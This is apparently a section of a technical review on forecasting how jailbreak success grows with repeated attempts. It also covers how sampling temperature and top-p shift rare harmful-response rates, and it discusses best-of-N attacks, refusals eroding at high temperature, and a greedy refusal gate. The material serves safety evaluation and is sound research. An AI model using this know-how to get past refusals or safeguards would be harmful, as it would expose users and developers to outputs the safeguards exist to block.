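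This is called the anchored estimator. In the simulated example, α is 0.4 and the miss rate after 100 attempts is 26.4%. Increasing the attempts to 1,000 multiplies the miss rate by (100/1,000)^0.4, or 0.398, which gives 10.5%. The forecast success rate is therefore 89.5%, compared with an exact value of 89.4%.

Feng and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for the forecast by putting the two ends of the interval for α into the formula. If the interval for α runs from 0.3 to 0.5, the forecast runs from 86.8% to 91.7%. This range leaves out the uncertainty in the starting point of 26.4%, which has a standard error of about 3.5 points if the 159 requests are treated as a random sample of possible requests.

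Tests of SABER covered three attacks, two target models and two judges, which makes 12 combinations. From 100 attempts at each of the 159 requests, SABER forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Its average error was 1.66 points, against 12.04 for the simple method of using each request's observed share of successes. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the 12 individual results average 1.66, which matches the abstract.

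Half of those combinations ended above 97%, which left little room for forecast error. On the other six, the average error was 2.5 points, against 17.3 for the simple method. The worst forecast was 82.5% for an attack that reached 88.6%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high. The overall average error grew to 2.1 points with 80 requests and 2.9 with 40.

The formula also works in reverse, to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate, but this estimate is much less stable. In the simulated example, reaching 95% takes about 26,000 attempts if α is 0.3, 6,400 if it is 0.4 and 2,800 if it is 0.5. Feng and colleagues tested this use over short ranges. Starting from 200 attempts, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts for attacks that actually needed 484, 320 and 223.

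Anchoring hides a poor fit, because the forecast passes through the measured rate at n whether or not a Beta distribution fits the data. When Zhang and colleagues tested a fixed disguise against the SAGE defense, they used an unanchored version with an extra group of requests that can never succeed. The fitted distribution gave 55.3% at 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 67.0%. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely, and a single Beta distribution could not represent both. Zhang and colleagues drew no conclusion about larger numbers of attempts. Anyone using the anchored formula can check for a poor fit by comparing the unanchored fit with the measured rate before extrapolating.

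### Does the exponent stay fixed?

Biroli argues that the power law itself is wrong. In Biroli's model, each request has a per-sample rate of e^(−E), where E measures how well the model resists that request and is normally distributed across requests. The rates are therefore log-normal. A log-normal distribution has fewer rates very close to zero than any Beta distribution, so fewer requests are extremely hard, and the miss rate eventually falls faster than a power law as the number of samples grows.

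The two shapes can be hard to tell apart in a small test. The Beta column uses Feng and colleagues' simulated requests. The log-normal column uses the mean (4.40) and standard deviation (1.76) of E that Biroli fitted to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The exponent is the average over the preceding tenfold increase.

| Attempts | Miss rate, Beta | Exponent | Miss rate, log-normal | Exponent |
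|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | | 76% | |
| 100 | 26% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 11% | 0.40 | 7% | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 4.2% | 0.40 | 0.4% | 1.2 |

The Beta and log-normal exponents are nearly the same up to 100 attempts. After that, the Beta exponent stays at 0.4 while the log-normal exponent keeps rising. The Beta exponent also rises at first, so a drift is evidence against a power law only if it continues beyond small N.

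Biroli measured an exponent that rose, on 400 requests from AdvBench, from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of leveling off. Biroli then fitted the log-normal model to data from up to 100 variations of each request and compared its forecasts with a separate run of 10,000 variations. For the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, the forecast miss rates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution. The log-normal forecasts still did better when Biroli repeated the test with a stricter judge, and with labels that needed both judges to agree. A plain power law was off by a factor of 20 in the worst case.

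This is good evidence for the log-normal shape on these models, but it is a weaker test of forecasting than it looks. Biroli drew 300 responses to each of the 100 variations, so the fit used 30,000 responses per request to forecast the result of 10,000. It extrapolated to new variations of the prompt, but not beyond the number of samples drawn. The difference between the two forecasts can also be unimportant in practice. On the smaller model, they were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and diverged only when the miss rate had fallen below 0.1%, by which point both put the success rate above 99%. Most of the experiments also added noise inside small open models, which an attacker cannot do to a commercial model.

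A continued rise in the exponent would explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts, and most of Feng and colleagues', were too low. A finite list of requests would also explain this, and a second disagreement centers on that possibility.

Halder and colleagues report that the growth of attack success changes form when the attacker adds specially optimized text to the request. Without it, the miss rate falls as a power law. With it, they find

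miss rate ≈ C k^(−ν) e^(−μk)

where the exponential factor eventually takes over. Their explanation starts from the safest prompts. Let s be the probability that one response to a prompt is safe, and let s_max be the highest value that s approaches across all prompts. If s_max is 1, some prompts are almost perfectly safe, and the average miss rate is a power law. If s_max is below 1, even the safest prompt has some minimum rate of harmful answers, and each further attempt multiplies the miss rate by at most s_max. The constant μ is −log(s_max), and ν depends on how many prompts lie close to the limit.

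Halder and colleagues prove this formula for large k, given a condition on how the prompts thin out near the limit. In their simplified physical model of text generation, a weak attack leaves some prompts almost perfectly safe, while a strong attack raises the probability of harmful output for all of them. In their experiments, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, departed clearly from a straight line under attack, while the curve for a stronger OpenAI model stayed nearly straight. They interpret the exponential form as a sign that the attack has overwhelmed the model's safety training.

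Biroli replies that any finite list of requests produces the same pattern, because after enough samples only the hardest request affects the miss rate. For a list of P requests, the miss rate after N samples is then (1 − p)^N / P, where p is the hardest request's per-sample rate. Biroli tested this on random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset followed the general curve until its own hardest request determined the miss rate, and larger subsets followed the curve for longer.

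The two sides agree about the mathematics, since Biroli's formula is the special case of Halder and colleagues' with ν = 0 and C = 1/P, but they disagree about what would happen with an unlimited supply of requests. If the attack gives every request a minimum rate, the change to exponential growth should stay at about the same k as the list grows. If the change comes from the length of the list, it should keep moving to larger k. Biroli's subsets show the second pattern, but for a different attack and mostly different models, so they don't settle what happened in Halder and colleagues' data. The obvious next step is to run the subset test on that data.

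The exponential ending is real on a fixed benchmark either way, but it may mislead someone forecasting attacks on requests outside the benchmark, because a longer list will probably contain harder requests.

### Forecasts for queries that nobody has sent yet

When a company releases a model, users will send it millions of new queries, mostly once each, and the danger comes from the few that are most likely to produce a harmful response. Jones and colleagues therefore need to estimate the highest per-query probabilities of harm, whereas forecasts for repeated attempts depend on the lowest, which belong to the most resistant prompts.

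They start by measuring the elicitation probability of each test query, which is its per-sample rate p. Sampling would give zero for most queries. For most of their experiments they instead chose a specific harmful output and calculated its probability directly from the model's token probabilities, which takes one pass through the model and can measure rates far too small to show up in samples. They convert each rate to a score,

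ψ = −log(−log p)

and rank the queries. Then they take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the score that one query in 10,000 or one in a million should reach. The justification is extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values drawn from many different distributions follow one of three general patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution.

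The line means that −log p for the most dangerous query falls as a power of the number of queries. Suppose one test query in 100 has a rate of at least 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 at least 10^(−5). Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 6 to 5, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies it by 5/6. One query in 10,000 should then have a rate of at least 10^(−4.17), and one in 100,000 at least 10^(−3.47), or about 0.03%.

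This gives the worst-query risk, the highest rate among the deployment queries. Simulating a deployment gives the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful response when the model answers each query once. Each simulated query gets a rate drawn from the test results or, for the rarest and most dangerous queries, from the extended line. The aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is likely to produce a harmful response.

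Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances and used small subsets to forecast risks in larger ones. When they forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings, which ranged from 100 to 1,000 test queries and 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries, 72% of forecasts were that close. Some errors were very large, and the average was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts of the aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20.

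The simpler method underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten. Underestimates are the more dangerous error here, since they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The simpler method is also called "log-normal", but in Jones and colleagues' version −log p has a log-normal distribution, whereas in Biroli's model p does. The method's failure is therefore not evidence against Biroli's model.

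The probability of one exact sentence is a poor stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term. The average forecasting error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the rates were higher and therefore easier to forecast. Three times out of four, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would exceed a rate of 50%.

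All of these experiments drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Real users can change what they ask after a release, and attackers adapt to the model they face. A small trial with real users helps with the first problem but not much with the second. A fit to ten points also depends heavily on which queries were in the test set. The deployments in the experiments were at most about a thousand times larger than the test sets. A popular service answers billions of queries, so a real forecast would have to extend the line much further than anyone has checked.

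### Rates too small to observe

Singh and Singh prove that adding more prompts cannot, in general, replace drawing more samples from each one. With n samples per prompt, the distribution of counts determines only the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n, where p is a prompt's per-sample rate. The miss rate at k depends on powers up to p^k. For any k above n, there are two distributions of rates that produce the same counts on average, however many prompts the evaluator tests, but have different miss rates at k.

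Singh and Singh give an example relevant to the dispute about the power law. If rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the miss rate follows a power law. They construct a short list of specific rates, with suitable weights, whose miss rate eventually falls exponentially. Both give the same distribution of counts for 64 samples per prompt, so no test with that many samples per prompt could distinguish them.

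How much this matters depends on the data. Singh and Singh used stored results with 10,000 samples per problem to calculate which miss rates at k = 1,000 would be compatible with the counts from only 16 or 64 samples. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and CodeContests contains programming problems.

| Problems and model | Miss rate at k = 1,000 | Range from 16 samples | Range from 64 samples |
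|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

The ranges from 64 samples are narrow, but they hold only if the evaluator knows the distribution of counts exactly. With only 100 to 150 problems, chance variation in the counts makes the real uncertainty much larger.

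A forecast can also be wrong when the data would have allowed a good one. On GSM8K, the 70B model solved 126 of the 127 problems more than 20% of the time and the remaining one 0.13% of the time. A beta-binomial fit to 64 samples per problem did not capture the one hard problem and predicted a miss rate of 0.001% at k = 1,000. The true rate was about 200 times higher, and at least 85 times higher after allowing for uncertainty in the measured rates. On the other three sets, the fit predicted too high a miss rate, but the error was much smaller.

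The same difficulty appears in any safety test where some requests never produce a harmful answer. Suppose a request has produced none in 100 attempts. If its rate is 0.5%, that result had a 61% chance of happening, and 1,000 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. If its rate is 0.01%, the result had a 99% chance, and 1,000 attempts have a 10% chance of producing one. If its rate is zero, no number of attempts will produce one. The 100 attempts barely distinguish these cases, so the forecast for that request depends almost entirely on the assumed distribution. Jones and colleagues can measure smaller rates by reading token probabilities, but a query outside the test set usually decides their forecast.

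## How temperature changes the per-sample rate

A prompt has a fixed per-sample rate only while the decoding settings stay the same, and a modest change in temperature can alter the rate of a rare behavior by a factor of ten or more. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The software turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

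probability of token i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ e^(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between the scores and shifts probability toward the tokens that were already likely, and raising it does the opposite.

When only two tokens are possible, the odds of the rarer one at temperature T are its odds at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T. Suppose the first token decides whether a response shows the behavior, and the token that leads to it has a probability of 0.1% at T = 1, or odds of 1 to 999. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares those odds, to about 1 to a million, and raising it to 2 takes their square root, about 1 to 32.

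| Temperature | Per-sample rate | At least once in 1,000 | Samples for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | about 692,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.005% | 5.1% | about 13,400 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 63.2% | 693 |
| 1.5 | 1.0% | 99.995% | 70 |
| 2 | 3.1% | practically 100% | 23 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 divides the per-sample rate by 19. The same change divides the probability of a 10% token by only 2.4, so rare options are the most sensitive to temperature.

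Real vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens, which can make the effect stronger. If 100 different tokens share the 0.1%, each with 0.001%, their combined probability rises to 24% at T = 2 and falls to 0.0007% at T = 0.7. Very high temperatures tend to produce nonsense because many tokens that make no sense in context each gain a little probability.

### Why a whole response can behave differently

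The software applies the temperature to each token separately, so the probability of a whole response need not follow the two-token curve. Three responses can each have a probability of about 0.1% at T = 1 and react to temperature in completely different ways:

| How the 0.1% arises | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice with a probability of 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| Ten choices with a probability of 50% each | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
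| 100 choices with a probability of 93.3% each | 10.2% | 0.1% | practically 0% |

Each choice is between two tokens. The last row could describe a model reciting a 100-token passage word for word. Each correct token is likely, but the model has to choose correctly 100 times in a row, and a lower temperature makes wrong choices rarer.

A harmful answer can combine the cases in the table's first and last rows. Safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of a response, according to earlier work cited in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026). A coherent, useful answer to a harmful request may therefore need an unlikely opening followed by a long run of likely tokens. Raising the temperature makes the opening more likely and the coherent continuation less likely. The same tradeoff affects problem solving, where the best temperature can depend on k.

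### Temperature zero

As T approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 100%. At T = 0, the software picks that token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. In principle, each prompt then has exactly one response, so its per-sample rate is either 0 or 1. Repeating the prompt produces the same response, so the at-least-once rate equals the per-sample rate for every k.

A behavior that is rare at T = 1 can either disappear or become certain at T = 0. The single choice at 0.1% disappears, but the 100-token recitation becomes certain because the model's top choice is correct at every step.

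In practice, some randomness remains because rounding varies with the size of the server's batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this can change which token ranks first when the top two scores are nearly equal. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of graphics processors also matter. It found the problem especially pronounced in models that reason at length, because a small early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

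This noise is a poor substitute for sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably across repeated runs, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied. Rounding can therefore change which token the model picks when two are about equally likely, but it will almost never make the model pick a token with a probability of 0.1%. A rare behavior can still appear if such a change early in the response leads to it.

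In Larsen's data, most variation in wording left the outcome unchanged. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of harmful requests, compared with 73.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. The judge's labels for the five responses differed on only 9.2% of requests for Qwen and 5.1% for Llama, and some of those differences came from the judge rather than the responses.

Hughes and colleagues found the same on commercial models. Sending a plain harmful request 500 times at temperature zero hardly raised the attack success rate. They also repeatedly sent attack prompts that had worked once, and at temperature zero most of these either kept working or kept failing. The average success rate over the six models was 32.8% at temperature zero (the table's caption gives 47%), not far above the 28.6% at temperature 1. However, resending a failed prompt often works at temperature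 1, while at temperature zero it will probably fail again.

### Cutting off the rare tokens

Top-p sampling can make a rare token impossible to sample. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold, and discards the rest. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

With a top-p threshold of 0.95, a token with a probability of 99.9% reaches the threshold by itself, so the alternative at 0.1% is never sampled. Any behavior that requires the alternative at that point therefore has a probability of exactly zero, however many samples are drawn. With top-p switched off, the same model has a 63% chance of producing the behavior at least once in 1,000 samples.

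Temperature and top-p interact. If the software applies the temperature first and the top-p threshold is 0.99, the rare token's probability stays at zero until the temperature reaches about 1.5, where the common token's probability drops below 99%. The rare token's probability then jumps to about 1%. Near that point, a tiny increase in temperature turns a behavior that never occurs into one that will more likely than not appear at least once in 70 samples.

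A clean test with top-p on is therefore weak evidence about a deployment without it. Top-p is also not a dependable safeguard, because it removes a token only when the probabilities of more likely tokens already add up to the threshold. Howard and colleagues note that this kind of truncation also keeps text coherent at temperatures that would otherwise produce gibberish, because it removes the least sensible tokens. This makes it more practical to use high temperatures, which carry a risk that the model will stop refusing.

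### Refusals at different temperatures

Larsen tested 876 harmful requests on four small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and collected five responses to each request at each of four temperatures, with top-p switched off. The flip rate is the share of requests whose five responses at a given temperature received more than one label (refusal, partial answer or compliance).

| Temperature | Average flip rate | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
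|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 19.4% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

Responses became less consistent as the temperature rose, but not more harmful on average. The share that fully complied was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some responses at that temperature may have been too incoherent to count as compliance. The low rate may also be due to the kind of request. By Larsen's figures, 112 requests for copyrighted text account for nearly all the full compliance on Llama 3.1 8B. A higher temperature makes it harder to recite a text, because reciting takes a long run of likely tokens.

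For safety tests, Larsen also recommends one sample at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when pooling temperatures. Larsen judged sample sizes by how often their results agreed with the majority label. On Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, a single response matched the majority label of all five responses 90.3% of the time, and the majority label of three responses matched it 94.8% of the time.

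Taking the majority label of three responses is a sensible way to find out what a model usually does with a request, but it usually misses rare behavior. If 1% of responses to a request are harmful, three samples will include no harmful response 97% of the time (0.99^3), and ten will include none 90% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes 299 samples. Using the majority label makes detection even less likely, because at least two of the three responses would have to be harmful, which happens 0.03% of the time. Taking more samples would make it even more likely that the majority label is "safe".

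The same limit applies to Larsen's estimate of how quickly an attacker would succeed. Among the 454 model-request combinations with at least one compliant response in 20, the median expected number of attempts was two. A request with a 1% compliance rate has an 82% chance of producing no compliant response in 20 and being left out, so the remaining requests are mostly those with higher compliance rates.

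Howard and colleagues tested higher temperatures on seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters, using software that cut off unlikely tokens. They identified the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding, then drew ten responses to each of those prompts. At T = 2, an average of 91.9% of the responses were still coherent refusals. Yet for 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten responses was coherent and not a refusal.

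These figures show that a model can lose fewer than one in ten of its refusals in a single sample, yet lose a much larger share when a user keeps trying. They do not measure harm directly, because a model should answer about half of the prompts in the full test set, and so some of the lost refusals were mistakes.

Howard and colleagues propose a defensive gate that first starts a response at temperature zero (greedy decoding). If that response is a refusal, the user receives it. Otherwise, the software discards it and samples at the high temperature as usual. The gate raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3% and added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for other prompts. Repeating a prompt that the gate catches achieves almost nothing, because each attempt produces the same greedy refusal. The gate doesn't help with requests that the model would answer under greedy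 decoding, and an attacker can still reword a request until it gets through.

### Attacks at different temperatures

Attacks can succeed at temperature zero because they reword the request between attempts. Hughes and colleagues reran their best-of-N attack at temperature zero. The attack changes the request's spelling and capitalization on every attempt. After 10,000 attempts per request, the success rate for Claude 3 Opus was 0.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1. The largest drop among the text models was 27.7 percentage points, for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

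At temperature zero, each variation of a request either works or does not. If s is the share of variations that work, then the chance that at least one of N random variations works is

1 − (1 − s)^N

This is the usual formula with s in place of the per-sample rate. All the randomness now comes from the prompt, and the chance of success still grows with every attempt. Setting the temperature to zero therefore protects against someone who resends the same text, but much less against someone who varies it.

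*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared three attacks on Llama 2 7B, an older open model. One attack succeeded on 1 of 50 requests (2%) at temperature 0 and 10 of 50 (20%) at temperature 1, a difference too large to plausibly be chance. Another attack's success rate stayed between 0% and 18% under all the conditions tested, with no clear trend. Changing the system prompt had a larger effect than changing the temperature. At temperature 0, an ordinary system prompt that gave the model a conscientious personality raised the first attack's success rate from 2% to 58%.

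Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found that temperature had almost no consistent effect. Changing it from 0 to 1 moved the success rate by at most 18 percentage points, in no systematic direction, and left the ranking of the attacks unchanged. But they used only ten prompts, so a single changed outcome could move a result by ten percentage points. They also reran attack prompts that had already worked, and some success rates were very high to begin with, including 96% for one attack. An effect on rare successes would be hard to detect in this test.

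### How all these results can hold

In the two-token formula, a higher temperature moves every probability towards 50%. This raises the per-sample rate of answering for requests that the model usually refuses and lowers it for requests that the model usually answers. The average per-sample rate across both kinds of request can therefore stay the same while the at-least-once rate changes a lot.

Suppose that half the prompts in a set have a 10% rate at T = 1 and the other half have a 90% rate, and that each follows the two-token formula:

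| Temperature | Average per-sample rate | At least once in 10, averaged over prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 55.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 82.6% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 93.7% |

A test with one response per prompt would show no effect of temperature. A test with ten would show a large one, because the prompts with a 10% rate become more likely to succeed at least once, while those with a 90% rate almost always do at any temperature above zero. The flip rate in this example also rises with temperature while the average doesn't, much as in Larsen's results.

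The studies used different models and measured different things. Larsen counted label changes, Hughes and colleagues counted requests that succeeded at least once in thousands of varied attempts, and Monteuuis and colleagues reran a few successful prompts. The results are consistent with temperature strongly affecting the probability of a rare response to a fixed prompt, but none of the studies measured that probability at levels like 0.1%. The nineteenfold drop between T = 1 and T = 0.7 was calculated for a single token, not measured in these studies.

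### Carrying a rate from one temperature to another

An evaluator who has measured a rate at T = 1 may want to know the rate at another temperature without repeating the test. The simplest rule is to raise the rate to the power 1/T, which closely approximates the two-token formula for small rates. Biroli argues that this exaggerates the effect of temperature and proposes

p(T) = e^(−α(1 − 1/T)) × p(1)^(1/T)

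where p(1) and p(T) are the rates for one variation of a request at temperatures 1 and T, and α is a constant for that request. The formula comes from a physical model in which a harmful response has to overcome two barriers, so that

p(T) = e^(−α − η/T)

The first barrier, α, is the same at every temperature. The second, η, depends on the variation and is easier to cross at higher temperatures. Setting T = 1 gives η = −log p(1) − α, and substituting this into the expression for p(T) gives Biroli's formula.

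The constant has a simple interpretation. No variation of the request can have a rate above e^(−α), however high the temperature, so this is a ceiling. The power rule applies to the rate as a fraction of the ceiling:

p(T) / e^(−α) = [p(1) / e^(−α)]^(1/T)

For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, Biroli's average α is 1.81, which gives a ceiling of 16.4%. A variation with a rate of 0.1% at T = 1 would then change as follows:

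| Temperature | Simple power rule | Biroli's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% |
| 0.7 | 0.005% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 1.0% | 0.55% |

At T = 0.7, the chance of at least one harmful response in 1,000 is 10.6% by this formula and 5.1% by the simple rule, compared with 63.2% at T = 1.

Biroli tested the formula on the same model with 100 harmful requests, using 100 variations of each request and 300 responses to each variation. Biroli estimated α only from the data at T = 1, then used the formula to predict the results at temperatures of 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5. The formula was more accurate than the simple power rule at all four temperatures, with an error 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller.

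A separate experiment in the same paper measured rates for 30 requests, with four variations of each. On average, 3.1% of responses counted as harmful at T = 0.5, 5.6% at T = 1 and 9.8% at T = 1.5. The two-token formula, applied to the 5.6% average, would give 0.35% at T = 0.5 and 13% at T = 1.5. Part of the difference between the measured and calculated rates comes from averaging, because some variations had rates as high as 50%, and temperature has little effect on rates near 50%, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main test.

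The main test is encouraging, but it covers one small model, and the variations were noise added inside the model instead of changes to the text. The formula also can't hold all the way down to temperature zero. As T approaches zero, it gives a rate of zero for every variation below the ceiling, yet Hughes and colleagues' attack succeeded on many requests at temperature zero. The formula also requires α, which Biroli estimates from many responses to each of many variations, so it can't be used to convert a published attack success rate without further data.

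### Settings that differ, go unreported or cannot change

Published attacks use different temperatures. The three that Park and colleagues compared originally used 1.0, 0.7 and 0. Park and colleagues ran their own main tests at 0 to remove sampling variation. Results at 0 are easier to reproduce but give little information about users who get responses at a higher temperature. Monteuuis and colleagues write that most papers neither fix nor report the temperature, so their results can't be compared. Later in the paper, however, they conclude from their own ten-prompt test that attack comparisons don't need to report it.

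Programs often leave the temperature out of a request. The provider's software then fills in a default, which differs between services and can change. For example, Larsen set one of the study's two judge models to temperature zero but didn't set a temperature for the other, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which therefore ran at the service's default of 1.0.

A safety claim based on tests at one temperature may not hold at another. Suppose an evaluator draws 2,995 responses to a prompt at T = 0.7 and none is harmful. This rules out a rate above 0.1% at that temperature with 95% confidence. If users get responses at T = 1 and a single choice between two tokens decides the outcome, a rate of 0.1% in the test corresponds to 0.79% in use. The upper bound on the chance of at least one harmful response in 100 attempts is then 54.7%, compared with 9.5% at T = 0.7. If the evaluator had tested at T = 0, the 2,995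 responses would have been close to a single observation repeated 2,995 times. In the same two-token case, finding no harmful responses would show only that the rate at T = 1 is below about 50%.

Some services don't let users set the temperature. OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in 2024, fixed both temperature and top-p at 1. An outside evaluator can't run such a model at temperature zero or measure how its rates change with temperature, but does sample under the same settings as other users. Anyone running a model with downloadable weights can choose any temperature, so a rate measured at one temperature does not limit what an attacker can get at another.

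## Why the temperature that maximizes the result can depend on k

The temperature that works best for one attempt per prompt can be a poor choice for a hundred. In 2021, Chen and colleagues reported that a version of Codex with 679 million parameters did best at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, with a top-p threshold of 0.95 in both cases. They advised tuning the temperature separately for each k. Two scores tuned to different temperatures don't lie on the same pass@k curve.

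One incomplete explanation is that a higher temperature makes the samples more diverse, and pass@k rewards diversity because only one sample has to be correct. That reasoning would apply equally to a single problem, for which the best temperature does not depend on k.

### One prompt has one best temperature

For one prompt and independent samples, temperature affects the at-least-once rate only through the per-sample rate p. The at-least-once rate rises with p for every k, so the temperature that maximizes p also maximizes the at-least-once rate, whatever k is. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make this observation in an appendix to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*.

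Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time at T = 0.2 and 3% of the time at T = 0.8. In 100 attempts, its chance of solving the problem at least once is 99.4% at the lower temperature and 95.2% at the higher one. Even if the responses at T = 0.8 are far more varied, the chance is lower because fewer of them are correct.

Slocum and colleagues also found that 30% to 40% of the solutions in a batch of 128 repeated earlier ones, and they describe this repetition as a major source of inefficiency. The per-sample rate already accounts for samples wasted on repeated wrong answers. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, its correct answers have a combined probability of at most 10%. A higher temperature helps with that problem only if it raises that combined probability.

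The same rule applies to a best-of-N attack on one request if each attempt uses a fresh random variation. The rate p is then the average over all variations. If the attacker instead sends each variation several times, each variation is effectively a separate prompt, and the best temperature can depend on the number of repeats. The rule can also fail when later attempts build on earlier ones.

### How a set of prompts moves the optimum

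A benchmark score is an average over prompts, and prompts can respond to temperature in different ways. A small change in a prompt's rate p changes its at-least-once rate by that amount multiplied by

k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

which is the slope of 1 − (1 − p)^k. At k = 1 this factor is 1 for every prompt. At k = 10 it is 9.1 for a prompt with a rate of 1% and only 0.02 for a prompt with a rate of 50%, so the same small change in p counts about 470 times as much for the first prompt. A temperature that hurts the easy prompts a lot and helps the hard ones a little can therefore lose at k = 1 and win at k = 10.

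Slocum and colleagues explain informally that a model given many attempts can do slightly worse on easy problems and still solve them. They tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 200 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, with 128 responses per problem. Temperature 1 was best on the easy and medium problems. On the hard ones, a higher temperature did worse than temperature 1 with few samples but better with many. The increase had to be small, since a temperature of 1.2 did poorly in nearly every test.

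They also argue that a higher temperature can help by increasing the variation in p between problems. Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, points out that this doesn't follow because, by Jensen's inequality, more variation in p lowers the average at-least-once rate for a given mean. Whether a higher temperature helps depends on which prompts' p it raises.

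Jeong gives a condition under which the best temperature cannot fall as k grows. At each temperature, a small increase must raise the rates of low-rate prompts by at least as large a percentage as those of high-rate prompts, or, if it lowers the rates, lower them by no larger a percentage. Under this condition, a small increase in temperature that raises the average at one k will not lower it at any larger k. If the average at every k also has a single peak as temperature varies, the best temperature either rises with k or stays the same.

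The proof starts from the effect of a small temperature increase on the average at-least-once rate. This effect is the average over prompts of

k p(1 − p)^(k − 1) × (proportional change in p)

The derivative of the average at-least-once-in-k rate with respect to temperature has the same sign as a weighted average of the proportional changes in the prompts' per-sample rates, where a prompt with rate p has weight p(1 − p)^(k − 1). Going from k to k + 1 multiplies each weight by 1 − p, so high-rate prompts lose the largest share of their weight. If low-rate prompts have the more favorable proportional changes, the weighted average cannot fall.

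The weight p(1 − p)^(k − 1) is largest at p = 1/k. At k = 100, prompts with rates near 1% therefore have the most influence on which temperature maximizes the result. Increasing a 1% rate by a tenth, to 1.1%, adds 3.5 percentage points to that prompt's at-least-once rate. Increasing a 0.01% rate by a tenth adds 0.1 points, and increasing a 50% rate by a tenth adds practically nothing.

### An optimum that rises and one that falls

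In Jeong's main example, half of the prompts are easy and half are hard, and the temperature can be anything from 0 to 1. The model succeeds on an easy prompt with probability 60% − 30% × T and on a hard one with probability 25% + 15% × T. The easy prompts always do best at T = 0 and the hard ones at T = 1, whatever k is. The best temperature for the average nevertheless changes:

| k | Best temperature | Average at T = 0 | Average at T = 0.32 | Average at T = 0.67 |
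|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42.5% | 40.1% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 75.7% | 76.6% | 75.4% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 97.2% | 98.5% | 99.0% |

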